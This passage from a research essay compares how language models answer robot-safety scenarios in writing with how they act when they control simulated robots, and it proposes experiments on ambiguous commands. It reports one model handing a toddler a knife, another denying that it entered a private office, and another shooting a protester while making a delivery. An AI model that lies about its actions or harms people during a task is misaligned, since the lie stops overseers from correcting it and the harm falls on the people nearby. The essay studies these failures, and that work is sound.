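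These results bear only indirectly on unclear commands, because "Water the plant" is clear and the difficulty came from the scene. The simulated helper also removed the hazard, whereas a person answering a clarification question only gives the robot information.

### Good answers in writing, worse behaviour in a simulated body

Newer models do well when they only have to describe what a robot should do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2026) compared these descriptions with what the models do when they control a robot. The study covered the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios.

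The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the scenarios were written questions, but they did much worse when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1, a much larger model, denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that the rates, such as 30 in 100, don't reflect how often these failures would happen in the real world. Comparing the two formats is more informative because both were tested on the same situations.

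Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the decline to models often failing to understand their surroundings, which suggests a problem with perception more than with unclear commands. But the count of 30 doesn't show what caused each case. A model could mistake the knife for something else, fail to notice that the person is a toddler, or misread the request. A clarification question would help with a misread request, but for the other two errors the robot needs to look again, and it may not detect that it needs to.

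The office case involves a different failure, in which the robot denies entering a room when it knows or suspects that it did. Misunderstanding the command or not recognising the door could explain why it entered the wrong room, but not why it denied doing so. Such a denial also makes it harder for people to correct a robot's wrong guess.

One reason for the gap may be that a written scenario already picks out the objects that matter. A sentence might mention only a toddler and a knife, while a camera image would also include the curtains, the cereal and many other objects. The tests of KnowNo, AmbiK, CATWAY and introspective planning also describe the scene in words. If the text lists two bowls, the model only has to notice that "the bowl" fits both, but a robot with a camera may not detect the second one. Scores from written tests are therefore probably closer to the best a robot could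 do than to what it would do in a kitchen.

A similar gap appeared in SafetyALFRED, a benchmark that tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families on six types of kitchen hazard. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), models that could accurately identify hazards in question-and-answer tests did markedly worse when they had to correct the hazards in a simulated home.

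Safety training for chatbots doesn't close this gap, since it mostly teaches them to refuse requests that are harmful in any setting. The roboticist George Pappas gives an example in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026): pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The action is the same in both cases, so the robot has to see where the hand is to know whether pouring is safe.

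A robot can fail even when it understands its order, and models differ a great deal. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put five models in control of a simulated delivery robot that was clearly ordered to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's results will hold for another, even from the same company. Harmful conduct also needs to be tested separately from ambiguity. For example, Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reported that when RoboHarm gave real robot arms plainly hazardous orders, the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials.

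### Comparisons still to make

None of these tests compares all three responses to the same unclear commands with people present. Derner's CATWAY tests cover acting, asking and refusing, but they are written tests with a scripted person. Whitney and colleagues' experiment with the Baxter robot had real people, but the robot's worst mistake was handing over the wrong spoon, and its only conservative default was to wait.

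A direct comparison would give the same commands to the same robot under three policies: always ask, always infer, and always use a conservative default. A fourth policy could choose among them. The commands would need to vary in ambiguity and in how much harm a mistake would do, so that they don't favour one policy. A hidden operator could control the arm, so that dropped objects and missed grasps don't affect the results.

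Tests with people in the room would include behavior that a simulation leaves out, such as answering carelessly or doing the job themselves when the robot takes too long. Researchers could time each job from the command to the finished result, including the time people spent answering questions and fixing mistakes. They could also record how often someone noticed a wrong guess before it mattered, since this largely determines whether acting first is safe.

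It would be unethical to let a robot hand real medicine to the wrong person, so researchers running such an experiment would have to use empty bottles and blunt knives. Participants who know the bottles are empty may pay less attention to the robot, and the experiment would then underestimate how often people catch a dangerous mistake.
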